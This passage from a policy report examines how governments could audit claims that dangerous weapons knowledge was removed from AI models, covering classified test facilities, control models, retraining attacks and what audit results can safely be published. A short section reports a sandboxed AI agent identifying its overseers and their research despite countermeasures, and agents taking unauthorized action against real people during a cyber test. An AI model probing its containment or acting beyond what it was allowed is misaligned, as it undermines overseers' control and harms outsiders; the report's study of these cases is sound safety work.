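A company would be a poor place to keep that file. According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the company protects its model weights with controls such as requiring a second employee to approve access and limiting how fast data can leave sensitive systems. These controls are meant to stop criminals, corporate spies and most other attackers outside governments, but not the most capable state attackers or sophisticated insiders, who would probably try hardest to steal a nuclear control model. The limit on data transfer also works best for very large files. Anthropic mentions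 weights of several terabytes, but the model from *Deep Ignorance* is only 14 gigabytes and could be copied out 140 times faster than a two-terabyte one.

The control model would probably be classified too, since the rules on Restricted Data apply to anything that contains the secret information. Training it only on public documents might not avoid this, because a set of documents selected to teach a model bomb design could become classified by compilation. A company that built such a model before asking whether it was classified could end up with something it wasn't allowed to have.

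That leaves the government to build it inside the facility, from weights the developer supplies. Some developers may dislike this because the government would end up with a version of their model trained on weapon design, and officials might find it too useful to delete after the audit.

There are safer controls, though each tests only part of the procedure:

- The experts can put a classified passage in the prompt and ask about it. The model then has the knowledge for as long as the conversation lasts, and nobody alters its weights. This shows whether the experts can recognize an informed answer, but not whether their questions can draw out knowledge buried in the weights.
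- The auditor can invent a technical subject, train a copy of the model on it, apply the removal method and see whether testers can find what is left. The whole exercise could take place outside the facility. An invented subject will probably be easier to remove than a real one, because nothing else in the training data overlaps with it.
- A weapons scientist can answer the same questions in writing, and colleagues can grade the answers alongside the model's. If the scientist's answers don't stand out, either the questions or the graders aren't good enough.

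The first option seems to offer the most benefit for the effort. It takes an afternoon of expert time, and the passage can stay on its current network. The auditor could combine it with the second option to be able to find buried knowledge.

### What changes when the target is removal

NNSA could let its experts ask Claude whatever they liked, but in a removal audit someone has to set the questions in advance so that the auditor can ask several versions of the model the same ones. The experts can still follow up freely afterwards, but the comparison should be based on those set questions.

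Refusals can hide what a model knows, so the auditor also needs a version without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests, which Anthropic calls a "helpful-only" model. Anthropic uses such versions in its biology tests when it has them, but its public description of the nuclear work doesn't mention one. Leaving the refusals in can make sense for an ordinary safety test, since users will encounter them too.

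Anthropic also distinguishes rule-out tests, which are meant to show that a model falls below a certain level of ability, from rule-in tests, which are meant to show that it has reached one. A removal audit is an extreme rule-out test. A model can pass an ordinary rule-out test despite a few correct answers, because the test only has to show that the model isn't good enough to be dangerous, but an auditor checking a claim of removal has to explain every correct answer.

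| Version of the model | What its answers show | What would probably have to stay in the facility |
|---|---|---|
| Before removal | Whether the model had the knowledge in the first place | Answers and logs |
| After removal | What an ordinary user could still get | Answers and logs |
| After removal and retraining on public documents | How easily an outsider could restore the knowledge | Answers and logs, and the new weights until someone reviews them |
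| Control model trained on classified documents | Whether the questions and the experts can detect the knowledge | Everything, including the weights |

The retraining attempts add the most to what the facility needs. It would need chips with enough memory for training and cleared staff who know how to fine-tune a model, who are seldom the same people who know how a weapon works. As in an enclave, routine attempts could run from a script that both sides approve, but anything more creative would need an engineer in the room.

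Choosing what to retrain the model on is harder. Retraining on classified documents would be the strongest attack, but the results would be hard to interpret, because the documents would teach the model new secrets as well as restore any it had lost. The attack would also be unrealistic, since a person who already has the secret documents has much less need of the model. Public documents are closer to what an outsider with a downloaded model would use. If the experts used these, the secret part of the audit would be the questions they ask afterwards.

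Even with public documents, the auditor has to determine whether retraining restores knowledge the model still held or teaches it something new. The auditor can divide the subject into two halves, retrain the model on the first and test it only on the second. If the model improves on the second half, it may have held that knowledge all along. But the first half may also contain clues to the second, so the auditor should repeat the test on a model that never learned the subject and compare the gains. Wei and colleagues did something similar to the first step when they held back one species of virus, and their results changed considerably when they held back a whole genus. How the experts divide the subject could therefore change the audit's conclusion.

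Suppose an audit puts 200 open-ended questions to each of the four versions in the table, and two experts each spend ten minutes grading every answer. The 1,600 gradings would take about 267 hours, or nearly seven weeks of full-time work for one person. Multiple-choice questions with a classified answer key would take almost no time to grade. Experts could also write them once and use them on many models, because the questions can stay secret as long as they stay in the facility.

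### Answers, logs and altered weights

The test leaves the facility with new files. Nobody seems to have published a procedure for handling them, but the general rules on Restricted Data suggest what one would involve.

The model's answers and the experts' grades have to stay in the facility until a trained classifier (here a person who decides what is secret, not software) has reviewed them. Software that runs a model often also saves the text of every prompt and answer in logs, sometimes in several places, and these are easier to forget. Retraining usually leaves behind copies of the weights from different stages. Somebody should turn off any saving the audit doesn't need before the first question goes in, because finding all the copies later is much harder.

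Reviewers can't read a model's altered weights and black out the secrets, as they can with a document. To declare the weights safe to release, someone would have to show that the model no longer contains the secrets it was trained on. That would be a removal audit of a model that certainly had the knowledge, and a wrong result would put classified information on the internet. No sensible official would approve the release, so the altered weights will stay in the facility or be destroyed there.

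The simplest rule for the unaltered copy is that it never comes back out either. The developer loses nothing, because it keeps its own original outside, and the facility can publish a hash of the weights it tested. The developer will want proof of deletion, because its trade secrets will be on a computer it can't inspect. The auditor may prefer to keep everything for a few years in case someone challenges the result. They need to settle this before the weights go in, while the developer can still refuse to hand them over.

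A short summary leaves the facility after a reviewer approves it. If the removal worked, that may be enough. If it failed, the developer needs to know what to fix, which an overall score won't show. As NNSA's list of indicators suggests, experts could describe the areas where knowledge remains in terms general enough to share, and the developer could filter those areas more strictly. The developer would probably have to remove more than necessary, including some useful physics, because nobody could show it exactly where the dangerous part begins.

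### A small pool of testers

Auditing the removal of nuclear weapons knowledge from a model requires people who understand the weapons, hold the right clearance and have an official reason to see the information. Ideally they also know how to question a language model. New clearances commonly take months, and a retired weapons scientist can't simply take on the work privately.

There seems to be no public count of cleared experts available to test AI models. Lawrence Livermore, one of the national weapons laboratories, employs nearly 10,000 scientists and researchers, according to Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026). Only some of them would know weapon design, and they already have other work. People who understand both weapon design and AI are probably even scarcer. In *Two Black Boxes*, Murphy stresses the urgent need for "shared literacy" between AI developers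 and nuclear policymakers. Her employer, the Institute for Security and Technology, runs a program that teaches mid-career national security professionals about AI.

Biology testing draws on a much wider pool of experts because most of the material requires no clearance. Anthropic had biodefense experts question Claude Opus 4 about bacterial and viral scenarios, and the consulting firm Deloitte did the expert red-teaming that compared Claude Sonnet 4 with other models. Anthropic withholds some of the thresholds and results from the public but shares its complete assessment with these outside testers. In the nuclear tests, by contrast, the testers know more about the result than the developer does.

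Still, few people have the highest level of expertise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets a threshold for models that could replace the world's leading specialists in developing new chemical and biological weapons, and suggests there might be hundreds of these specialists. If there are 300, an audit with 15 expert graders, the number Ackerman and colleagues used, would need one in 20 of them.

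Models are also starting to surpass many of the experts who test them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports a score of 0.59 on a multiple-choice virology test with images, on which human experts averaged 0.221. Multiple-choice tests can be graded with an answer key, but an expert who grades free-text answers and knows less than the model may not be able to tell an excellent answer from a plausible mistake. Most filtering research so far has used small open-weight models, such as those in *Deep Ignorance*, for which this is less of a problem.

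Developers save experts' time by using automated tests where they can. SecureBio, Deloitte and Signature Science helped Anthropic build two long virology tasks that run without human testers. For Opus 5, Anthropic used only automated tests of biological risk, with no expert red-teaming or trials with human participants, because it judged that the model was no more capable overall than one it had already assessed. That is reasonable for a routine release, but automated tests alone would be weak evidence that weapons knowledge had been removed, because the developer may have tuned its filter to pass them.

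Demand for nuclear testers could fall too. In 2025, Anthropic's main weapons threshold covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The thresholds in its July 2026 policy cover only chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic may still want nuclear tests, but its policy now has no nuclear threshold to test against.

Testers also have little time. A 2026 executive order set up voluntary government vetting of the most advanced models for up to a month before release (Associated Press, *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, 2026). NNSA's experts spent a year on Claude before they began to design the classifier. A month might be enough to run an existing set of classified questions and a few retraining scripts, but it wouldn't be enough to write the questions, build a control model and find the people.

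The arrangement also depends on one agency and its relations with each developer. In February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to let the military use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) reports an NNSA spokesperson's statement that the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and uses of the company's technology. The break was not complete, since by June Anthropic and US agencies had worked together on finding security flaws in classified government systems. It is unclear whether the nuclear tests continued, but if they stopped, Anthropic couldn't have hired a private firm to take over.

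## How government institutes use classified partners

Anthropic worked directly with NNSA, but a developer that wants government testing now usually deals with a civilian institute, such as CAISI in the United States or UK AISI in Britain. The institute signs the agreement, receives the model and has staff who know how to test it. When the testing involves weapons secrets, the institute works with a classified partner, which may be a nuclear weapons agency, a defense laboratory or an intelligence service.

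Splitting the work has practical advantages. A weapons laboratory has cleared experts and approved networks, while a civilian institute can hire machine-learning engineers and talk to companies without clearing everyone involved. Developers probably also find it easier to hand an unreleased model to an agency that neither spies nor builds weapons. CAISSI could also hardly afford to duplicate its partners' resources. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, puts CAISSI's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's.

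### What each handover loses

The developer gives the model to the institute, which passes it to the partner. The partner sends back a judgment but usually keeps the secret questions and the model's answers.

| Handover | What passes | What the recipient can't check |
|---|---|---|
| Developer to institute | The model, sometimes without its safeguards | What the developer removed, unless it also shares the forget set or the filter |
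| Institute to classified partner | A copy of the model and the test software | Whether the copy behaves like the developer's finished product |
| Classified partner to institute | Scores, or only a judgment | Whether the questions were good and the grades were right |
| Institute to developer | A summary and perhaps some advice | Which answers caused concern |

The detail lost when the partner reports its results to the institute probably does the most damage to a removal audit. Suppose the partner has 200 secret four-option questions, 20 on each of ten topics. The developer's filter has worked on nine topics, where the model guesses, but has missed the tenth, where the model gets 16 out of 20 right. Its total is about 61 out of 200, or 30.5%. A model that guessed on every question could score 31% by luck, so an institute that received only the total would conclude that the knowledge was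 gone, even though the partner could see that the model scored 80% on the tenth topic.

The partner could report ten scores under code letters instead of topic names. The institute would then know that the removal was uneven, but not for which topics, and someone would still have to confirm that the scores themselves revealed no sensitive information.

It also helps if a few people at the institute have clearances and can read the partner's full report. They could judge whether the questions were good, but they couldn't pass the details on to the developer, so the details would be lost between the institute and the developer instead of between the partner and the institute.

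### The 2024 plan for classified tests

President Biden's national security memorandum on AI, issued on October 24 (White House, 2024), made this division of labor official policy. It made the US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, the government's main contact for developers and put it in charge of voluntary unclassified testing for biological, chemical and cyber risks. It made the Energy Department, mainly through NNSA, responsible for nuclear and radiological testing, and the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence service, responsible for classified cyber testing.

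NNSA received the most detailed instructions. It had 120 days to develop the ability to test models quickly, with facilities that could run classified tests using Restricted Data and secret information about threats. The memorandum also called for automated tests, an interface for human red-teamers, and legal and technical arrangements for moving models, including open-weight ones, into the facilities. The Energy Department then had 30 days to complete its first evaluation of a leading model after NNSA received it at the right classification level.

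The evaluations had to cover the ordinary model and, where appropriate, versions that testers had fine-tuned to perform better. Auditors also use fine-tuning to look for knowledge that can be restored, so these evaluations are closer to a removal audit than most government testing is. But the memorandum called for testing how dangerous a model is, not whether a developer had removed anything, and there is no public sign that NNSA has ever used these powers to check a removal claim. To do that, it would also need the version from before removal, a control model that can answer the test questions correctly, and the developer's account of what it tried to remove.

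Agencies had 30 days to share their results with the institute, subject to the rules on classified information. The institute would then tell the developer about any serious danger and recommend what to do. In a nuclear test, those rules could prevent agencies from sharing most of the useful detail.

The Energy Department also had to report to the President at least once a year and state whether its testing methods were adequate. Outsiders need this information to interpret a clean result, but the memorandum did not require the department to share it with developers or the public.

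The same report had to include recommendations for any corrective action needed to prevent unauthorized disclosure of Restricted Data under the Atomic Energy Act. A developer that volunteered its model for a safety test could therefore learn that the government also considered the model a legal problem. This is a reason for developers to settle the legal consequences of a bad result before handing over a model.

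For biology and chemistry, the White House asked mainly for planning. The Energy Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the institute had 210 days to draw up a roadmap for classified evaluations, in consultation with the Defense Department. The Energy Department had 270 days to set up a pilot project with facilities for such tests. The start was probably slower partly because no US agency is responsible for biological secrets as NNSA is for nuclear ones. The expertise is spread across several departments, so the government first has to decide who writes the questions.

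The roadmap also discusses how to keep outsiders from mistaking the evaluations for "offensive capability development". The Biological Weapons Convention bans countries from developing biological weapons, and a secret government project that tests how well a model can help make one could look suspicious to a rival country. A removal audit would look more suspicious, because its staff would deliberately restore dangerous knowledge to a model and might also build a control model with more of that knowledge than the original had.

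These deadlines all fell after Biden left office in January 2025. Axios had warned two months earlier that the testing partnerships might not survive the change of administration. Some did, but it is unclear whether the agencies finished the biological and chemical roadmap or opened the pilot, or how much of the memorandum still guides their work.

### TRAINS and the testing agreements

The Testing Risks of AI for National Security Taskforce, or TRAINS, survived and gives the institute one channel to many classified partners, so the institute doesn't have to negotiate with each one separately. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the institute set up the taskforce in November 2024 and chairs it. The first members came from the Defense Department, including NSA; the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories; the Department of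 Homeland Security; and the National Institutes of Health, the government's medical research agency. By May 2026, more than ten agencies were taking part.

The members lend experts and equipment, and jointly develop test methods, assess risks and conduct red-teaming. Their subjects include nuclear, radiological, chemical and biological security. TRAINS would be a sensible place to organize a removal audit because it brings together people who know the classified information and people who know how to test models. However, NIST's public description of the taskforce doesn't mention removal.

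CAISI gets the models through agreements with developers. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first ones in August 2024, and CAISI later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined on May 5, 2026.

NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes terms that would suit a removal audit. The agreements allow testing before and after release and support testing in classified environments. Evaluators from across the government may take part and regularly give feedback through TRAINS. Developers frequently supply models with reduced or removed safeguards, so a refusal is less likely to hide knowledge that remains in the model.

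CAISSI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some on unreleased models. NIST doesn't say how many used classified questions. There is no public sign that any of them tested a removal claim, but CAISSI has stopped publishing its research, so outsiders might not hear about such a test.

The agreements would need two additions for a removal audit. First, the developer would have to supply a matching model that still has the knowledge, or at least a checkpoint (a saved copy) from before unlearning. If the developer filtered the training data instead, no earlier version contains the knowledge, so it would have to train a second model from scratch. Developers could afford this for models the size of those in *Deep Ignorance*, but not for a leading commercial model. Second, the developer would have to describe what it removed in enough detail for the partner to choose relevant questions.

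Participation is voluntary too. In June 2026 the White House was still urging Meta to submit its models for review (Hale, 2026, *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*). Also, none of the five companies named above made the models, such as Evo 2, used in the best-known public tests of filtering.

A government needs no agreement with the developer to test a model that anyone can download. O'Brien and colleagues released their models, so a weapons laboratory could copy the filtered and unfiltered versions onto a classified network and ask both the same secret questions. This would be an easy first trial of a classified removal audit. The models are small, so both might fail every question, but the laboratory would still learn whether its procedure worked.

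CAISI also uses outside companies to write questions, as it did with Scale AI for the chemistry benchmark DualChem. The two work together under a research agreement announced in February 2025. Max Fenkell of Scale told FedScoop that the company could repeat the exercise in any field the government cares about, but that officials must analyze the results and make the policy decisions. In a removal audit, a contractor could write the unclassified part so that the classified partner's experts work only on the part that requires them.

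### A secret benchmark for hacking

The most formal US arrangement for classified testing covers only cyber capabilities. It comes from Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026. The order gave the Treasury, NSA and CISA, the government's civilian cybersecurity agency, 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at advanced cyber tasks. They also had to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".

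A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building is above the threshold. The NSA director decides after consulting other officials. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The developer and the government choose those partners together. Agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate". The order expressly doesn't authorize any mandatory licensing or approval of new models.

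The White House finished its voluntary framework for testing AI models' hacking abilities on time, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). In August, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported that the White House hadn't disclosed the document, the metrics or the date when companies would start using the framework.

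The order does not cover biological, chemical or nuclear knowledge, and there seems to be no public counterpart that does. The closest are NNSA's nuclear tests and the biological and chemical evaluations planned in the 2024 memorandum. Neither has a publicly known threshold or a named official who decides whether a model has crossed it. An agency could have a secret benchmark for these subjects.

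Copying the cyber arrangement wouldn't be enough for a removal audit, because the cyber arrangement is meant to identify unusually capable models. A benchmark for that purpose needs hard tasks, and a model with a fair amount of dangerous knowledge might fail all of them. A removal audit also needs many easier questions to detect partial knowledge.

Keeping the questions secret would prevent a developer from tuning its filter to them, as it can with WMDP. But even a bare verdict reveals some information if the developer can ask repeatedly. Suppose a model that still has the knowledge has a 5% chance of passing the secret test by luck. If a developer submits 20 different versions and their chances are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass. The order sets no limit on the number of requests. An auditor would have to limit submissions, or write new questions for each one,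 and report how many versions the developer had tried.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes. It proposes adding assessors from federally funded research centers, which already have secure facilities and don't depend on AI developers for money. Cleared agencies would still make the final decision.

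The centers it names, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, are suited to cyber work. For nuclear knowledge, the obvious candidates are the weapons laboratories, which are also federally funded research centers. One laboratory could write the questions and another could grade the answers. This would be slower, but at least a second laboratory would review the partner's judgment before the developer receives it as a single sentence.

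### Britain puts cleared staff inside the institute

UK AISI relies on partners too, but it requires its own chemical and biological researchers to get high-level clearances. Its job advertisement *Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio* (2026) makes the appointment conditional on Security Check clearance, which allows regular access to Secret material. The successful candidate must then undergo Developed Vetting, the level for regular access to Top Secret material. Candidates should normally have lived in Britain for five years for the lower clearance and around ten for the higher one.

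In an older advertisement for a similar role, *Research Scientist*, UK AISI limited applicants to people who could pass Developed Vetting, which it noted largely meant British nationals. That rules out much of the international pool of AI researchers, but UK AISI gets staff who can understand both the model and, if the partner agrees they need to see it, a classified report about it.

The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the institute also recruits from the intelligence agencies, and that its staff of roughly 100 includes weapons inspectors, public health researchers and code breakers. The interim director, Adam Beaumont, was previously chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's electronic intelligence agency, according to UK AISI.

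UK AISI's partners are harder to identify. The UK government's February 2025 announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, says that UK AISI will work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) to assess the risks of leading AI models. It also names the National Cyber Security Centre, the Laboratory for AI Security Research, the Home Office and the wider "national security community". Dstl is the natural partner for chemical and biological tests because it does Britain's research on defending against chemical and biological weapons at Porton Down. The announcement doesn't say that Dstl writes or grades questions for UK AISI.

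The 2026 advertisement says the chemical and biological team will work more closely with the security services over the next year than it ever has. It also lists Dstl, the Ministry of Defence, the health department and the UK Health Security Agency as possible sources of useful experience, but this isn't evidence that they take part in the tests. None of these documents names the Atomic Weapons Establishment, which builds Britain's warheads, and UK AISI doesn't include nuclear weapons among the main risks it says it studies. The institute also says it can't publish its full methods and research objectives because the work is sensitive, so some partnerships may be secret.

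UK AISI has come closer to a removal audit than the other arrangements. Its researchers helped build the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance*, and in October 2026 it published an assessment of filtering in open-weight protein models, which appears to be the study by Maiwald and colleagues.

The study does not appear to have used classified questions. For a classified audit, Dstl would need to supply a test of knowledge that isn't in the open literature, and UK AISI's cleared staff would need to run it on the same filtered and unfiltered models. If the classified and public tests gave similar results, auditors would have more reason to trust the public test on its own. Dstl would probably have to agree in advance to let UK AISI publish that comparison, since even saying that the two tests matched would reveal a little about the classified one.

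A classified partner would also want to know how well the institute can contain the models it tests. In April 2026, UK AISI described an experiment in which an AI agent ran inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. Despite the institute's first countermeasures, the agent identified UK AISI by name, worked out who one of the human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. Later that year, UK AISI reported that agents in a routine cyber test had taken sustained, unauthorized action against real people and organizations.

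Most removal tests only ask the model questions, which is safer than testing it as an agent. Agent tests better reflect what a user could do with the finished product, but a model that can explore the partner's computer might copy secrets into its logs. The partner should probably run each test on an isolated machine that holds nothing else.

### Europe and the allies

The EU's AI Act allows the EU AI Office to demand access to a general-purpose model and appoint independent experts to evaluate it, legal powers that CAISI and UK AISI lack. These powers may not cover specialized biological models like Evo 2, which is unfortunate because several of the clearest removal claims concern such models.

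The AI Office also has no weapons laboratory, and under the EU's treaties national security remains the responsibility of each member state. For nuclear knowledge, the office would probably have to ask France, the only EU member with nuclear weapons, and French secrecy rules would limit what it could learn. It isn't clear whether the office has any classified partner, and there is no public case of it checking a removal claim. It would need an agreement with at least one national laboratory, and a rule on whether it can act against a developer using evidence the developer isn't allowed to see.

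Other countries mostly cooperate in the open. UK AISI has announced agreements or joint statements with institutes or governments in France, Australia and Germany. An international network of institutes compares test methods and has run joint exercises. One in 2025 covered AI agents, including leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. None of this work is publicly known to have involved removing weapons knowledge from models.

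The closest relationship is between the British and American institutes. Under an April 2024 agreement, they share research, access to models and expert staff, according to UK AISI's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership*. They jointly tested versions of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release in late 2024. In July 2026 they published a joint assessment of the cyber abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model.

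Secret questions are harder to share between countries. A country that receives another's intelligence normally can't pass it on without permission, and the United States can share Restricted Data with Britain only through the channels set up under their 1958 agreement. Each border therefore adds another step at which detail can be lost. If Dstl found weapons knowledge remaining in an American developer's model and told UK AISI, which told CAISI, which told the developer, the developer might learn only that an allied government was concerned.

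Allies could avoid much of this by sharing the model instead of the questions. Each country would test the same weights with its own secret questions, use a hash to confirm that the files matched, and share only its verdict. Suppose each test has a 50% chance of detecting the knowledge if the model has it, and the auditors start out thinking there is a 50% chance that it does. One clean result lowers that estimate to 33%, and a second lowers it to 20%, provided that the tests miss different things. American and British experts have exchanged nuclear information for decades, so their questions may have the same gaps, in which case the second result would lower the estimate by less. The developer of a proprietary model would have to give both countries a copy, but each country can download an open-weight model itself.

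## What can be published about the result

Governments can share audit verdicts with each other privately, but customers, researchers and legislators have to rely on what the auditor publishes. People looking for a model to misuse also rely on it. The table shows how much an auditor could release.

| What the auditor publishes | What a reader who wants evidence gets | What an attacker gets |
|---|---|---|
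| Pass or fail | A verdict, with no sign of how hard the auditor looked | After a fail, the name of a model worth trying |
| Total scores | A comparison with guessing and with other versions of the model | A ranking, if several models took the same test |
| Scores by topic | A warning if the removal was uneven | The topics worth asking about |
| Methods | A way to judge how likely the test was to find the knowledge | A rough idea of how much effort to bring |
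| Single questions | A sense of how hard and how relevant the test was | A hint about which steps experts find difficult |
| Answers | A check on the grading | Possibly usable instructions, and a guide to them if the grades are attached |
| A recovery method that worked | A finding that others can repeat | The removed knowledge |

The danger doesn't rise steadily from row to row, since a description of methods is often safer than a list of topic scores and much more useful to an honest reader. The auditor can say how many questions there were, who wrote them, how often two graders agreed and how many versions of the model the developer submitted, because none of these details contains a dangerous fact.

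The most useful extra number to publish is probably the detection rate, which is how often the experts found the knowledge in a control model known to have it. Without it, readers can't tell whether the test was thorough.

To interpret a total score, the reader also needs to know the number of questions, the score before removal and, if possible, the score of a model that never learned the subject.

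Publishing a score for each topic isn't worth the risk when the test is small. Luck could explain most of the differences between topics, so a careful reader can't conclude much from them, but an attacker can still start with the highest-scoring topic. The auditor could report that the removal was uneven and share the results by topic only with the developer.

The auditor should also be somewhat vague about retraining results. Readers need to know whether recovering the removed knowledge cost tens of dollars or hundreds of thousands, but not the exact settings. The auditor could give the cost as a broad range, name the general method (such as fine-tuning), and give the full procedure to another evaluator, who would repeat it and publish only whether it worked. A second panel could likewise regrade the model's answers and publish only how often it agreed with the original graders.

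To show that the withheld part wasn't rewritten later, an auditor can publish a hash of the complete report on the day it is finished, with a long random number mixed in so that nobody can test guesses about the contents. A court or legislative committee that obtains the report years later can use the hash to check that it has the original, but not that the original was accurate.

### How a changed total can expose one question

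Even total scores can reveal something about a single question if the auditor publishes them before and after replacing it. Suppose the auditor has a secret set of 122 questions, the same size as WMDP's held-back set, and reports that a model answered 41 correctly. The auditor then replaces one question, tests the same model again and reports 40.

If the model gives the same answers each time, the change must come from the replaced question, so the model answered the old question correctly and the new one incorrectly. A total of 42 would mean the opposite. If the total stayed at 41, the model got both right or both wrong, so anyone who learned one result would know the other.

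This matters only if someone knows the old question, which is plausible. Auditors retire questions because they have leaked, and they may publish a retired question to show readers what the test is like. An attacker could combine that question with the two totals and learn that the model answered it correctly.

A model can answer a question correctly by guessing, so a correct answer doesn't prove that it knows the answer. Suppose the attacker thought there was a 30% chance that the model knew. A correct answer to a four-option question, where a guess succeeds a quarter of the time, would raise that estimate to 63%. A correct answer to an open-ended question that nobody could guess would raise it to nearly 100%.

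Rounding the score gives limited protection. Each of the 122 questions is worth 0.82 percentage points, so swapping a right answer for a wrong one would change a score rounded to the nearest whole percent about 82% of the time. Rounding to the nearest five points would cut that to about 16%, but the attacker would still learn the answer whenever the rounded score changed.

The auditor could also add random noise to the total, a technique called differential privacy. If the noise comes from a Laplace distribution (a sharply peaked bell shape) with a scale of two questions, someone who started at even odds about the retired question could never become more than 62% confident. The noise would shift the score by 1.6 points on average, small next to the 7.7-point margin from luck on a test this size. The auditor must not repeatedly release the same total with fresh noise, because readers could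 average the noise away.

An easier solution for most audits is to replace 20 or 30 questions at once. Readers can then infer very little about any one question from the change in the total.

### What an attacker can learn from silence

Publishing only the passes lets people draw conclusions about the models missing from the list, even though it gives credit to careful developers and never directly identifies a dangerous model.

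If auditors publish only passes, a model without a published result becomes more likely to still have weapons knowledge. Suppose the developers of 100 models all say they have removed this knowledge, but 30 of the models still have it. Auditors correctly assess 60 models chosen at random, find 18 failures and 42 passes, and publish only the passes. The 18 models that failed and the 40 that nobody tested then have no published result. Twelve of the untested models also have the knowledge, so 30 of the 58 unreported models have it, or 52%, compared with 30% before anyone published anything.

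If r is the share of models that keep the knowledge and a is the share that auditors test, the chance for an unreported model is:

r ÷ [1 − a(1 − r)]

The problem gets worse as audits become more common. If auditors tested 90% of the models, the figure for an unreported one would be 81%. If a developer announces an audit and no result ever appears, an attacker can infer the result without any calculation.

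The same numbers allow a comparison of several policies:

| Policy | Models the public knows passed | Chance that an unreported model keeps the knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Publish every result | 42 | 30%, but the 18 failures are named |
| Publish only the passes | 42 | 52% |
| Publish half the passes, chosen at random | 21 | 38% |
| Publish nothing | 0 | 30% |

Withholding every result keeps an attacker's chance of picking a bad model at 30%, but it leaves the public with the same chance. A hospital or school that would have chosen one of the 42 good models has to choose without knowing which ones they are.

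How much the attacker gains depends on skill. Someone who can tell whether a model's answers are correct can download one model after another and would need about two tries at 52%, or a little over three at 30%, so the information wouldn't save them much work. It would help a novice more, because a novice can't check the answers and would choose a model by its reputation.

Real audits also make mistakes. If the tests missed the knowledge in one out of five models that had it, the chance that an unreported model has the knowledge would fall slightly, to 49%, but about 8% of the models with published passes would also have it.

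The best solution is probably to audit models before release. If the developer fixes or withholds a model that fails, readers of the published result can't download the failed version. This doesn't help with open-weight models that are already public.

### Silence at CAISSI

CAISSI has moved towards withholding everything. In August 2026, Congress started asking why the center had suddenly stopped publishing reports on how safely certain AI systems performed, according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. The White House didn't answer the AP's specific questions about CAISSI.

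There may be a good security reason, but other explanations are possible. The center has no permanent leader and has lost staff. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, and critics worry that its findings could be altered or toned down to suit the technology industry. Others think being closer to the President could bring the center more prominence and money.

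Earlier, in May, the government also gave no explanation when it took down a web page about its agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*, a Reuters story published by ARY News. The link later redirected visitors to the center's site.

In the example above, publishing nothing protects everyone equally because the auditor would have kept quiet whatever the result. An agency has to announce this rule in advance for people to believe it. If it publishes results and then stops without explanation, outsiders can't tell whether it has adopted a rule or received a result that somebody disliked.

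### The framework that companies couldn't photograph

The White House has withheld the rules for testing advanced models under its voluntary review framework. The framework, which comes from Executive Order 14409, covers hacking rather than weapons knowledge, but it is the clearest recent case of a government deciding how much to say about a secret evaluation.

When the White House announced on August 3, 2026, that the framework was finished, it would not say who had seen it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Officials went through the document with invited companies the next day. They planned to give the details only to participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

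Before the August meeting, companies had seen a draft of the White House framework for testing AI models and sent back changes. Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) reports that at the meeting they could look at the final version but not scan or photograph it, so they largely relied on memory afterwards. The final version had no process for companies to publicly report harm caused by an unreleased model. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* found that the framework was still unpublished on September 10.

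The executive order explains some of this secrecy. It classifies the process for measuring a model's hacking abilities and doesn't require anyone to publish the framework. But when reporters asked in August why the whole framework was private, the White House didn't respond, according to Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*.

The government gave its reasons only after a lawsuit. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the documents in August under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on September 1. In its complaint, the group called the arrangement a "secret de facto regulatory regime" (quoted in Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*). The government soon produced 132 pages, but Marcus (2026) wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that they revealed very little.

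In a September 15 court filing, Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four kinds of record, including the framework's text and legal basis. It had reached an agreement with the government that month, but the government then declined to hand over the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

The refusal came in a letter of October 30. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), a summary on a small news site, reports that the government found 30 records totaling 60 pages. The framework is seven pages long. Another seven pages are a draft executive order, which the government identifies as the record on its legal authority. The remaining 46 pages are messages to AI companies about which "trusted partners" may use a model before its release.

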